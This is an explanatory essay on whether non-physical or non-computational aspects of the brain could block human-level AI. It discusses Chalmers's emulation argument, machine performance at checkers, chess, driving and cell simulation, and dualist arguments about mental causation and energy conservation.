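# Whether non-physical or non-computational aspects of the human brain would limit human-level AI

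## What the question asks

Human-level AI is an artificial system that does the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical person. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and throughout that time some people have held that no machine could achieve it because the human mind draws on something machines lack. René Descartes had already argued in the seventeenth century that a mechanism could not produce the open-ended way people use language, which he credited to an immaterial soul. Later writers have pointed to mathematical insight, quantum processes in the brain, and consciousness.

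People often conflate these proposals, though they have very different consequences for machines. Someone may grant that a machine will one day out-argue any lawyer and still insist that it will feel nothing, a claim that by itself would not limit what AI can do. Someone else may have no opinion about feelings but hold that no program can do what a mathematician does, which would limit AI if true.

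### Human-level AI as performance

The definition above judges a system by its outputs, whatever goes on inside it. Much of the research literature does the same, usually under the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them, the first of which is to focus on capabilities over processes. On their account, a system can qualify without thinking or understanding as people do, and without being conscious. They leave out consciousness partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine, so nobody could apply a definition that required it.

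Morris and colleagues grade AI systems on performance, ranked against adults who have the relevant skill, and on generality, the range of tasks over which that performance holds up. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, reaches the 99th percentile on performance but plays only chess. Their "Competent AGI", which they consider the best match for most older definitions, has to equal the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks but does not need a body.

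Other authors set the bar a little higher or lower. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers requires a system at least as intelligent as an average human. *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, tested across ten cognitive domains, and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Test scores can also depend on the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its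 reasoning state between requests. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and lists continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the things still missing.

Everything on Hassabis's list is a shortfall in performance, and he evidently expects engineers to fix it within a few years. The standard chosen for human-level AI matters a great deal for judging when AI will meet it, but much less for judging whether something about brains makes meeting it permanently impossible.

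Judging a machine by its outputs also does not require it to pass for a person. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, an interrogator asks typed questions to try to tell a machine from a human. A machine as intelligent as the interrogator could fail this test simply because its way of answering was not human.

### Doing a task and experiencing it

Philosophers have older terms for the distinction between a machine's performance and what may lie behind it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines "weak AI" as the view that machines act intelligently, or will, and "strong AI" as the further view that such action can be real intelligence. The article sorts objections to AI by the same distinction. Claims of behavioural disability are that there is something machines will never manage to do. Claims of subjective disability are that a machine has no experience,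 or does not mean or understand anything by its words, however well it performs.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or there being something it is like to be a system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that machines cannot think because thought is a kind of conscious experience and machines cannot have conscious experiences. If both premises are true, machines cannot think in this sense, but they might still be able to draft a contract or find a proof. To show a limit on performance, the argument needs another premise, that some task cannot be done well without conscious experience.

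Human-level performance might depend on conscious experience. If experience affects behaviour in ways that nothing else could, a machine without it would fail at some task. Treating performance and experience as separate questions allows for this possibility, but anyone who thinks they are connected would need to explain how, and name a task that a machine without experience would fail.

### Non-physical and non-computable

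Arguments for a limit on performance usually start from the claim that something in the brain is either non-physical or non-computable. Something non-physical, such as a soul, would be outside the world that physics describes. In mathematics, a function is computable if some finite program gives the right output for every input. By extension, a process is computable if a program can work out what it will do to any desired accuracy or, where chance is involved, can calculate the correct probabilities. The program may run on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has as much time and memory as it needs.

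Whether an aspect of the brain is physical is independent of whether a computer could do what it does. All four combinations make sense, though it is easy to assume that no computer could do what something non-physical does.

| | Computable | Non-computable |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | Ordinary law-governed physics, such as a heart pumping blood | A physical process that no program can simulate, such as the quantum process the physicist Roger Penrose believes the brain uses |
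| **Non-physical** | A soul that follows rules a program could also follow | A soul whose decisions no program could reproduce |

The rule-following soul is the least familiar of these. In *The nature of mental states*, Hilary Putnam (1975) describes organisms as "probabilistic automata". Such an automaton has a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and of each movement. The table does not specify what the states are made of, and Putnam notes that a body and soul together could be a system of this kind. This shows only that a rule-following soul is possible. Putnam also grants that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, and a description that left out what matters in the soul would not help anyone reproduce its behaviour.

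*How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True* (Chalmers 1990) describes a more concrete case. In a computer simulation, one part of the software runs an environment with its own regularities, and a separate part runs the thinking of the creatures that live there. Suppose the creatures evolve until they can do science, work out the laws of their environment, and wonder whether their own minds obey them. Their minds do not, because the processing takes place on a computer outside their universe. A creature that looked inside its head would find it empty. Relative to the physics of their world, these creatures have non-physical minds that move their bodies, as Descartes thought people do, but each of those minds is a program. If their physics allowed them to build large enough computers, having non-physical minds would not stop them from writing that program again and getting the equivalent of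 human-level AI.

So a soul does not by itself imply a limit on AI. Non-computability does not straightforwardly imply one either, since engineers can use physical processes that they cannot simulate. The combination at the bottom right of the table is the most threatening to AI, but showing that nobody could produce such a thing artificially would still take a further step.

### The emulation argument

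The case that machines can reach the human level has a compact form in Chalmers's 2010 paper. Emulation, in his usage, means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. Lightly reworded, the argument goes:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
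4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. "Defeaters" are things that keep people from using a capacity they have, such as a catastrophe, a loss of interest or a ban.

Chalmers defines a machine as any complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way, and observes that every other organ of the body seems to be one. A system can obey laws that no program can follow, so Penrose can accept that the brain is a machine and still reject the next step, that people will be able to emulate it. One argument for that step is that biological knowledge and the power to simulate what biologists find are growing steadily. Another is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes to any desired accuracy, so simulating enough of them will emulate any machine. The principle that computers can do this is an unproven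 conjecture, closely related to the physical Church–Turing thesis. The step from emulation to AI is mostly a matter of definition, because an emulation reproduces approximately human behaviour and a system that behaves that way counts as AI.

Chalmers sorts the argument's best-known critics by which premise they reject. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) denies that the brain is a machine. He took Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to show that people surpass any machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) and Penrose (1994) deny that any computational machine could emulate human thinking. John Searle (1980) and Ned Block (1981) allow that a machine could emulate human thinking, but deny that it would thereby have a mind or be intelligent. Searle's case is the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without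 understanding any Chinese.

Chalmers thinks all five are mistaken, but his reply to Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose does not depend on that. The argument does not require the AI to be a conventional computer, or even a computer. If, as Penrose says, the brain is a physical system that exploits non-algorithmic quantum processes, engineers might build a device that exploits them too. Dreyfus rejected the idea that the brain follows explicit symbolic rules, but he allowed that it might work more like a connectionist network, in which many simple units act in parallel. Neural networks of this broad kind now underlie the leading AI systems.

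In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers makes the same argument against the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who holds that people exceed every Turing machine while AI cannot. If people are natural systems and do exceed Turing machines, then nature contains processes that make this possible, and Bringsjord has given no reason why only brains could use them. This argument assumes that the extra ingredient is part of nature, so it doesn't answer someone who locates it in a soul outside nature.

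Chalmers says that perhaps the most important remaining objection to the possibility of human-level AI is a dualism like Descartes's, in which something non-physical plays a substantial part in driving the brain and behaviour. He says such processes might still be emulated or created artificially, but this is not obvious, and if they cannot be, human-level AI may be impossible. He finds little evidence for a dualism this strong, though he is sympathetic to milder kinds, and he does not call the matter settled.

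Refuting a premise of the argument would not establish the opposite conclusion, because brain emulation is only one route to AI. Chalmers also lists machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming, and machine learning produced today's systems without emulating a brain. Even proof that nobody can copy a brain would therefore not show that AI has a ceiling. A critic would have to show that there is some task at which every route fails.

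### The behavioural stipulation

Searle and Block do not dispute what the emulation would do, so they need a different answer. Chalmers answers them by stipulating that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, with "behaviour" meaning a system's physical outputs. Dispositions matter because intelligence includes how a system would respond to problems it has not yet been given.

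He argues that the conclusion matters even if it seems true by definition, because systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious or "truly" intelligent. A reader who objects to the word "intelligence" here can use another word without changing the prediction.

The stipulation doesn't cover whether an AI has experiences, whether it understands what it writes, or whether its thoughts are about anything. Chalmers believes that a system that duplicated the brain's internal computational structure, and not just its outputs, would also duplicate the important inner aspects of mind, but he keeps this view out of the argument. The stipulation also leaves out moral questions, such as whether it is possible to wrong or hurt a machine, because the answers depend on the machine's inner states, which performance test scores can't establish.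 Some things people do are also excluded because they are not tasks in the required sense. Writing a letter that comforts a grieving friend is a task whose result a reader can judge, but feeling sorry for the friend while writing it is not a task unless the feeling makes a difference to the letter.

The question is whether something about the human brain lets people do at least one task that no artificial system could ever do as well.

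"Artificial system" includes more than digital computers. A device built around Penrose's quantum process would count, but a cloned human would not, because the term covers only systems that are made rather than grown. The phrase "because of what brains are" excludes other possible limits on AI, such as cost, war or a ban.

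## The argument from tasks that machines already do

Suppose the sceptics are right and brains do have something that computers lack. Computers have beaten the world's best chess players anyway. A short argument starts from this observation, and it works without settling what minds are:

1. Suppose that human brains have a link to a metaphysical realm, some part of reality beyond physics, and that silicon chips have no such link.
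2. Machines that run on silicon chips play checkers and chess at least as well as the best people, drive cars with fewer crashes than human drivers, and simulate the life of a cell.
3. If a machine without the link does a task as well as people do, then lacking the link does not stop machines from doing that task as well as people.
4. So lacking the link does not stop machines from matching people at tasks like these, or AI from advancing.

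Line 1 grants the sceptic the link at the outset, and nobody can deny line 3 without contradiction. That leaves the facts in line 2, and the question of how much "tasks like these" covers. Taken strictly, the premises support the conclusion only for the tasks on the list, and anything further is extrapolation. (A believer in the link could reply that perhaps chips have it too, but then it would give people no advantage over machines.)

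Chalmers's reply to Bringsjord also appears in brief in a comment on the LessWrong post *Could Robots Take All Our Jobs*. The reply has no force for someone who thinks the brain is only part of what produces human thought. The argument from tasks is addressed to that person. It also works unchanged if a non-computable physical process replaces the metaphysical link.

*Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book on the dangers of AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a closely related argument. It argues that even if some aspect of biological thinking were very hard to build into machines, AI could do the same work in a different way. Its example is Deep Blue, which found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov.

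### Checkers and chess

Checkers is the clearest case because it has a mathematical answer. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, led the team behind the program Chinook. Its matches against the champion Marion Tinsley were inconclusive. Tinsley beat the program in London in 1992 and had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007). Schaeffer's team was also working on a proof, and ran dozens of computers almost continuously from 1989 to find it. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), the paper that announced the result, reports that the game has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

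This result holds for the standard starting position. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* overstates it by saying that Chinook ran through every possible board configuration. Chow (2007) pointed out in *Checkers is a draw*, the day after the announcement, that the team had computed perfect play from arbitrary positions only where few pieces remain. This makes no difference in an ordinary game, which begins from the standard position, because a program that follows the proof never needs an answer for the positions the proof leaves out.

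The proof shows that a perfect player can always secure at least a draw from the opening position, so no opponent can beat it, whatever realm the opponent's mind has access to. Schaeffer acknowledges that a person who played perfectly could draw. Checkers skill also includes setting traps for opponents who make mistakes, which Chinook does too. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that Chinook had surpassed human players more than a decade before the proof.

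Chess has far too many positions for a proof of this kind, and nobody knows what perfect play would lead to. A mind with some special insight could therefore, in principle, beat every existing program. To see whether any human mind comes close, one has to look at results. Chess players use Elo ratings, which turn a difference in strength into an expected score per game (a win counts 1 and a draw ½). For a player rated *d* points below the opponent, the expected score is

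1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Computer rating lists put the strongest engines, such as the free program Stockfish, at around 3600. For a gap of 700 points, the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.017 per game, or fewer than two points in a hundred games, which Carlsen at his peak might have earned through three or four draws. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings against other engines and people earn theirs against people, so the two scales may not match. But match results support it. Vladimir Kramnik, the last reigning world champion to play a serious match against an engine, lost in 2006 to Deep Fritz, which ran on hardware far weaker than today's. Specially constructed positions, including one that Penrose made famous, can still mislead an engine, but they seldom decide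 real games.

### Driving

The sceptics have pointed out that driving, unlike a board game, doesn't take place in a tiny, fully visible world. An article in Mind Matters (2021), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, raised the question of how autonomous cars would manage where eye contact with other drivers is important. It described American roads as too sanitised to show what AI would need to match people.

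The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has since compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in four American cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and about 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes in those years, while human drivers mostly don't report them, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. TechSpot gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

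A count of 64 is small, but chance would rarely shift it by more than about 16 either way, and even then Waymo's rate would be below half the human one. Choosing which crashes to keep involved judgement, but about half of all human crashes are never reported to the police, so the comparison probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

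Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover more driving, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Its researchers adjust the human benchmark for the districts where the cars drive most, and they raise the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
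| IIHS, police-reportable, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Waymo, any injury, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death, through June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's reports on its own safety deserve some suspicion, but its injury figure is close to the institute's and has barely changed as the mileage has grown. In an earlier update, at about 170 million miles, Waymo also reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

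Whatever Waymo's cars do in place of eye contact seems to work with pedestrians and cyclists, the road users whose intentions a driver most needs to read. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians, while its cars had 7. For crashes that injured cyclists, the estimate is 65 and the actual number is 9. Among the types of crash, the improvement is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, at 48%, perhaps because a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

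This evidence has limits. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. The cars operate at Level 4, meaning that they do all the driving under certain conditions, and no vehicle can yet drive itself under all conditions. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a low crash rate doesn't show that the cars drive better than an alert professional (though human-level AI, as defined here, only has to match a typical person). Cars can also get advice from remote staff in confusing situations. Someone who believes that driving depends on a non-physical or non-computational aspect of the brain could say that the staff supply it. That would be an odd argument, because the staff advise only occasionally and the cars make the split-second decisions themselves.

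### Simulating a living cell

Cell simulation belongs in the argument because it bears on whether a program can reproduce what living matter does and so, eventually, what the parts of a brain do. Unlike the other tasks on the list, it doesn't show a computer matching a human ability, since nobody simulates a cell in their head.

The cell is JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to little more than the genes it needs to live and divide. It has 493 genes, according to *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, which describes a whole-cell model as one that calculates how the state of an entire cell changes over time from the chemical and physical interactions within it and with its surroundings. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the complete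 cell cycle this way in three dimensions. The simulated cell reads its genes, makes proteins and runs its metabolism. It grows as new lipids and proteins enter its membrane, copies its chromosome at a speed that depends on how much raw material the metabolism has supplied, and then divides.

The real cell takes about 105 minutes to grow and divide. The simulated cell came within two minutes of that on average, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. It also matched measurements of RNA message lifetimes, protein distribution and the number of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. One simulated cycle took six days on two graphics processors, about eighty times slower than the bacterium. ScienceBlog reports 50 simulated cycles and about 15,000 processor-hours for the main analysis.

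The simulation provides only limited evidence about brains. It averages over the motions of individual molecules and does not track atoms. The team also used imaging data to constrain how the cell grows and repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments, so part of the agreement comes from fitting. If some non-physical influence made the cell grow slightly faster, fitting the growth to the data could have hidden the effect. A neuron is also far more complicated than this bacterium, and the human brain has hundreds of trillions of connections between neurons.

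The cell simulation counts against vitalism, the old doctrine that living things run on something beyond chemistry. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who thought the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry". His examples included human free will and the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed. A program can now simulate growth and reproduction in the simplest living cell from chemistry and physics alone. Believers in a soul still defend Kelvin's claim about free will, but many of them never supposed that bacteria had souls and would have expected the simulation to succeed.

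The same method could in principle be applied to the brain, and either result would be informative. Suppose researchers simulated one person's brain using accurate measurements of it and everything known about how neurons work. If the simulation behaved as the person does, then nothing left out of it was necessary for the behaviour. If it didn't, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the measurements or the model, and researchers would look for it by checking each part of the simulation against living tissue. If they corrected every such mistake and some neurons still fired when nothing in the simulation would make them fire, that would be evidence of a missing ingredient and would show where in the brain it acts.

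Even a perfect model would not match a real cell exactly, because chance events make each simulated bacterium different from the next. Thornburg and colleagues therefore compare averages and spreads with those of real cells. A simulated brain would likewise fail the test only if its behaviour fell outside the person's normal range. Nobody is close to running this experiment on a human brain, but its results could one day support the claim that there is a link that affects behaviour. The absence of such a link from present-day simulations of bacteria does little to refute that claim.

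### When a missing ingredient would matter

The cases suggest a general test. A special ingredient in the brain limits machines at a task only if both of these are true:

- People need the ingredient to do the task.
- No method without the ingredient gets an equally good result.

If a task can't be done without the ingredient, then people who do it must be using the ingredient. But people might need a soul to do something that a machine can do well by other means. Arguments that go from what is special about human thought to a limit on AI usually don't establish that no other method works. Even if people need the ingredient and no other method works, AI might not be limited, because engineers might be able to build the ingredient into a device, as Chalmers suggests they could with Penrose's quantum process.

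Most birds need to flap their wings to fly, but machines don't. A fixed wing gives lift when an engine and propeller push it through the air fast enough. Aircraft are far better than birds at carrying loads across an ocean, but still worse at landing on a twig or crossing the Sahara on a few grams of fat. Whether machines match birds therefore depends on how one specifies the task, and a fair specification must describe the result without requiring the bird's method, such as flapping.

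Chess is another example. Deep Blue found good moves by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions, and modern engines combine search with neural networks that judge positions. These engines now outplay any person, so even if Kasparov needed something beyond physics to find good moves, lacking it doesn't limit machines at chess. Their success doesn't show whether Kasparov had such an ingredient, because a machine's success at a task is evidence about what the task requires, and only very weak evidence about how people do it.

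We can imagine an ingredient that would pass. Suppose people's souls could perceive playing cards lying face down in a sealed room, and no physical signal carried the information out. People outside the room would need their souls to name the cards, and a machine there could only guess. A non-physical mind would then give people a lasting advantage at a task anyone could score. There is no good evidence that people can do this, but a sceptic about AI needs a task like it, where success depends on an ingredient that machines lack.

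### Were the examples picked to succeed?

The obvious objection is that someone chose the tasks on the list because machines do them well. The list leaves out invention, judgement and social skill, which are what people have in mind when they say that humans have something special. William Dembski, a mathematician and prominent advocate of intelligent design, makes this objection in Mind Matters. He grants that the programs that play chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* are impressive, but says that they "prove nothing" about the larger question of what computers can be made to do. A participant in a discussion on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog adds that programs could beat people at parts of an IQ test as early as the 1970s, and that none of this helps anyone drive a car or cure cancer.

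Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, explains why games are a poor sample of the tasks a human-level AI would face. A game-playing program can usually see the whole state of its world and choose from a short list of legal moves. It may be useless at anything else, as Tomasik says Deep Blue was at everything except chess. Real-world tasks come with no such list. Even an agent that can only type fewer than fifty letters on a screen has more possible messages than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tomasik believes that brains are machines, and offers this as a reason to expect slow progress, not as evidence for anything beyond physics. But someone who thinks that non-physical or non-computational aspects of the brain would limit AI could use the same point to explain why machines would win at chess and still fail elsewhere.

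The complaint is correct about checkers and chess. Machines' success at them shows that the link is unnecessary for games of that kind, and a believer who always thought it mattered only for deeper things can accept this without changing their view. If the list contained only board games, the argument would be weak.

It is less convincing about driving, which has no list of legal moves and no equivalent of a fully visible board. The sceptics themselves used driving as an example of what narrow programs would not achieve. The participant on Aaronson's blog was right that vocabulary programs would not lead to driverless cars, which engineers built using other methods. But the argument from tasks requires only that some machine without the link does the task, not that one program's skill spreads to another task.

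Tomasik's own illustration has held up less well. Writing before the current language models, Tomasik considered a program that learns to be funny by typing one letter at a time, and expected it to produce mostly garbage for a very long time. Language models now write fluent text a fragment at a time. They learned to do this mainly by predicting what comes next in text that people had written, a method that makes little use of the trial and error Tomasik had in mind, even though the number of possible messages is as large as ever.

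The best answer to the charge of cherry-picking is to look at tasks that the opponents chose. Descartes said no mechanism could use language in an open-ended way, which is now the most familiar thing AI does. If Anyone Builds It describes how, ten years ago, some people accepted that machines could play chess, because chess is cold and logical, but doubted that they could ever make art or poetry. It also cites research in which people preferred AI images to human ones. Machines have also proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians, which on most accounts is a form of invention.

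These failures make the next claim of the same sort harder to believe, but they don't refute it. If some tasks really do need the link, machines would master the other tasks first, people would keep guessing wrongly about where the boundary lay, and progress would eventually stop. Until then, the record would look much like that of a world with no boundary. But believers who could once name "language" or "art" now have to name something narrower, and each time they narrow the claim after the fact, it predicts less. If the claim is only that the link matters for whatever machines haven't done yet, no result could count against it.

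To meet the two conditions for invention, judgement or social skill, the believer would have to name a result that other people can check, such as a new drug, a sound verdict or a successful negotiation, and then explain why no method without the link could produce one as good. Saying that people use insight addresses only what people need, but the second condition covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. Making that condition plausible would take either a proof or a very long record of failure. Penrose and Lucas saw this and tried to supply a proof.

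The argument from tasks gives fairly strong support to the claim that AI can go on advancing. Even if a few tasks need the link, people have it and can supply it where necessary while machines take over more of the rest. A limit on scientific invention would be the most serious, because improving AI takes invention, but human researchers would go on doing that part. The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that machines will reach human-level AI in the full sense, because that covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks and a single permanent exception would prevent it.

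## If the mind is not physical

The argument from tasks is compatible with brains having a link to something beyond physics, but it does not specify what the link does. Most people who believe in such a link are dualists, who hold that mind and body are fundamentally different kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), in its 2025 revision, cites a 2020 survey in which 22% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness, and 51% accepted or leaned towards materialism, the view that the mind is ultimately physical.

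### Dualism and behaviour

Substance dualists believe that the mind is a thing in its own right, as Descartes took the soul to be. Property dualists believe that there is only the body, but that it has non-physical properties, such as the felt quality of a pain, as well as physical ones, such as mass and electric charge. This difference has little bearing on behaviour, because either a soul or a non-physical property could move muscles or have no effect. The important question is whether the mind affects the body. Interactionism is the view that a non-physical mind changes what the brain and body do. Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain produces experience but experience has no effect on behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* gives the example of someone who winces at a sharp pain. If epiphenomenalism is true, the same process in the nervous system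 causes both the pain and the wince, and the pain itself has no effect.

Suppose two brains are in exactly the same physical state and receive the same signals from the senses, but only one of them has experiences. If experience has no effects, both people will behave in the same way, or have the same chances of behaving in any given way. The person without experiences will be just as able to prove theorems or write letters of condolence. So lacking experience would not reduce a machine's performance. Engineers might still be unable to build something that does what the physical brain does, but the obstacle would be the brain's physics.

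Some other views have the same consequence. Leibniz thought that mind and body never affect each other and stay coordinated because God arranged it. The philosopher E. J. Lowe suggested that some brain events cause behaviour through a mental state, but that the behaviour is always what one would expect from the laws of physics. A simulation that followed only the physics would then get the behaviour right, even though a mental state helped cause it in the real brain.

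In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Cutter imagines a demon that knows the complete physical state of the world and all the laws that matter obeys when no mind interferes. The demon uses this knowledge to predict what the atoms in a person's brain will do. If the mind changes what those atoms would otherwise do, some of the predictions will be wrong. Only a form of interactionism on which the demon is sometimes wrong could limit human-level AI.

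It seems obvious that pain makes people cry out, which is one reason to think that the mind has effects. William James argued in 1890 that if mental states did nothing, there would be no reason for them to have evolved. The philosopher Frank Jackson replied that evolution often produces useless by-products, such as the weight of a polar bear's warm coat. But a thick coat has to be heavy, whereas the known laws of physics don't explain why a brain state has to come with a feeling. James's argument therefore still counts against epiphenomenalism. It doesn't favour interactionism over materialism, because a materialist who thinks that pain is a brain process can also say that pain makes people cry out.

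### The interactionist case against human-level AI

An interactionist who wants to show that human-level AI is impossible needs something like this argument:

1. A non-physical mind makes the brain do things that physical causes alone would not make it do.
2. People need these effects to do some cognitive task, and no other method does the task as well.
3. Nothing artificial can produce the same effects.
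4. So no artificial system can do that task as well as people, and human-level AI is impossible.

Most of the philosophical debate is about line 1. Line 2 restates the two conditions from the argument from tasks, and an interactionist could easily be right about line 1 but wrong about line 2. For example, the soul might affect the brain every day, but only by choosing between two equally good words, which wouldn't make anyone better at anything.

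### Causal closure

Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If it is true, the mind does not make the kind of difference described in line 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) describes how scientists have changed their minds more than once about whether a non-physical mind could move matter. In the early seventeenth century, the mechanical philosophers thought that matter moves only when other matter hits it, so a soul could not move anything. Newton's physics allowed forces as well as impacts, and early Newtonians added mental and vital forces to gravity and magnetism. After physicists accepted the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century, a mental force could still exist, but it had to follow strict laws, since a force that arose spontaneously might create energy. Many people in the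 late nineteenth century believed that the mind stores up "nervous energy" and releases it in action. Belief in such forces faded during the twentieth century, as physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required forces beyond those at work outside living bodies.

Causal closure is therefore an empirical conclusion, and the evidence for it is good but indirect. Physiologists can explain how a nerve cell fires, but nobody has traced every impulse behind a decision and checked that each had a sufficient physical cause. If a soul acted on only a few cells, and only while a person was making a decision, experiments on isolated neurons would probably not have detected it.

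Some dualists think existing evidence supports their view. Cucu's *Turning the Tables* argues that a complete physical explanation of voluntary action would have to explain why the first neurons in the sequence start to fire faster. No research had been devoted to this question, so Cucu reviewed the known ways of exciting a neuron and found none that could plausibly start a voluntary action while conserving energy. This is weak evidence for a soul, because neurons in a waking brain are always active and receive signals from thousands of others, so there may be no first neuron that needs a push from outside. Cutter, who is sympathetic to souls, is more cautious and says nobody has identified an event in the nervous system that clearly departs from what physical causes would produce. On Cutter's account, people who believe in such departures infer them from a prior belief that the mind is not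 physical.

### The conservation of energy

Leibniz and many later critics thought that they could refute interactionism without examining any brains. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, set out the objection roughly as follows:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains.
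3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

A brain takes in and gives off energy constantly, so "conserved" can't mean that the total stays the same. It means that the energy in any region changes only by as much as flows across the region's boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to counting the people in a room where nobody is born or dies, so that the number changes only when someone uses a door. In mathematical form,

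∂ρ/∂t + ∇·**J** = 0,

where ρ is the density of energy at a point and **J** is its flow. An interactionist can replace the zero with a quantity that differs from zero only when and where a mind is acting.

This fits the reason physicists have for expecting conservation. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if the laws of physics are the same at all times, and momentum if they are the same everywhere. The converse also holds, so conservation fails where this uniformity fails. A soul would break the uniformity because, as *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) points out, it acts in a person's body today, and not on the Moon or five hundred years ago. Anyone who says that energy is conserved in brains has therefore already assumed that no non-physical minds act on them, which is what the objection was supposed to show.

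Cucu and Pitts think dualists should accept that energy is not conserved where minds act. They reject the popular alternative that the mind only moves existing energy around, because a mind that did this at particular times and places would still break the uniformity of physical laws that conservation depends on. They conclude that a decent objection to interactionism has to come from studying the brain.

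Their reply seems right, but it makes it harder to argue that the soul will limit AI. If a mental force conserves energy, it has to obey strict laws, and a program could probably follow them. If it doesn't, energy with no physical source should appear in working brains, and nobody has reported finding any.

### Where a mind might act

Quantum mechanics seems to offer a way for the mind to act without adding energy. In the standard interpretation, the physical state of a system often fixes only the chances of various outcomes, so the mind could perhaps choose among them. The best-known proposal comes from the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who developed it first with the philosopher Karl Popper and later with the physicist Friedrich Beck. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the sending cell may or may not release a packet of chemical transmitter. Eccles believed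 that the mind influences whether it does. The version he published with Beck in 1992 models this release as a quantum process, and mental units called "psychons" each act on a bundle of about a hundred neurons to change its probability.

In *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*, Summhammer (2024) calculates how a mind could do this at the axon hillock, where a neuron's outgoing fibre begins and its impulses start. Ions there constantly bounce off other particles in directions that are random according to quantum mechanics. A mind could start an impulse by selecting the directions of a few thousand ions. This would not violate any conservation law, though it would briefly cool a very small region. Those ions have only about 10⁻¹⁷ joules of thermal energy in total, while the brain uses about 20 joules every second, so measuring the brain's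 overall energy use would not reveal the intervention.

But conservation laws are not the only laws involved. Summhammer describes the required sequence of events as possible but extremely improbable. If it happened whenever somebody decided to lift a finger, the probabilities given by physics would be wrong. In the quantum version of causal closure, prior physical circumstances fix the probability of every physical event, so a mind that changed those probabilities would violate it.

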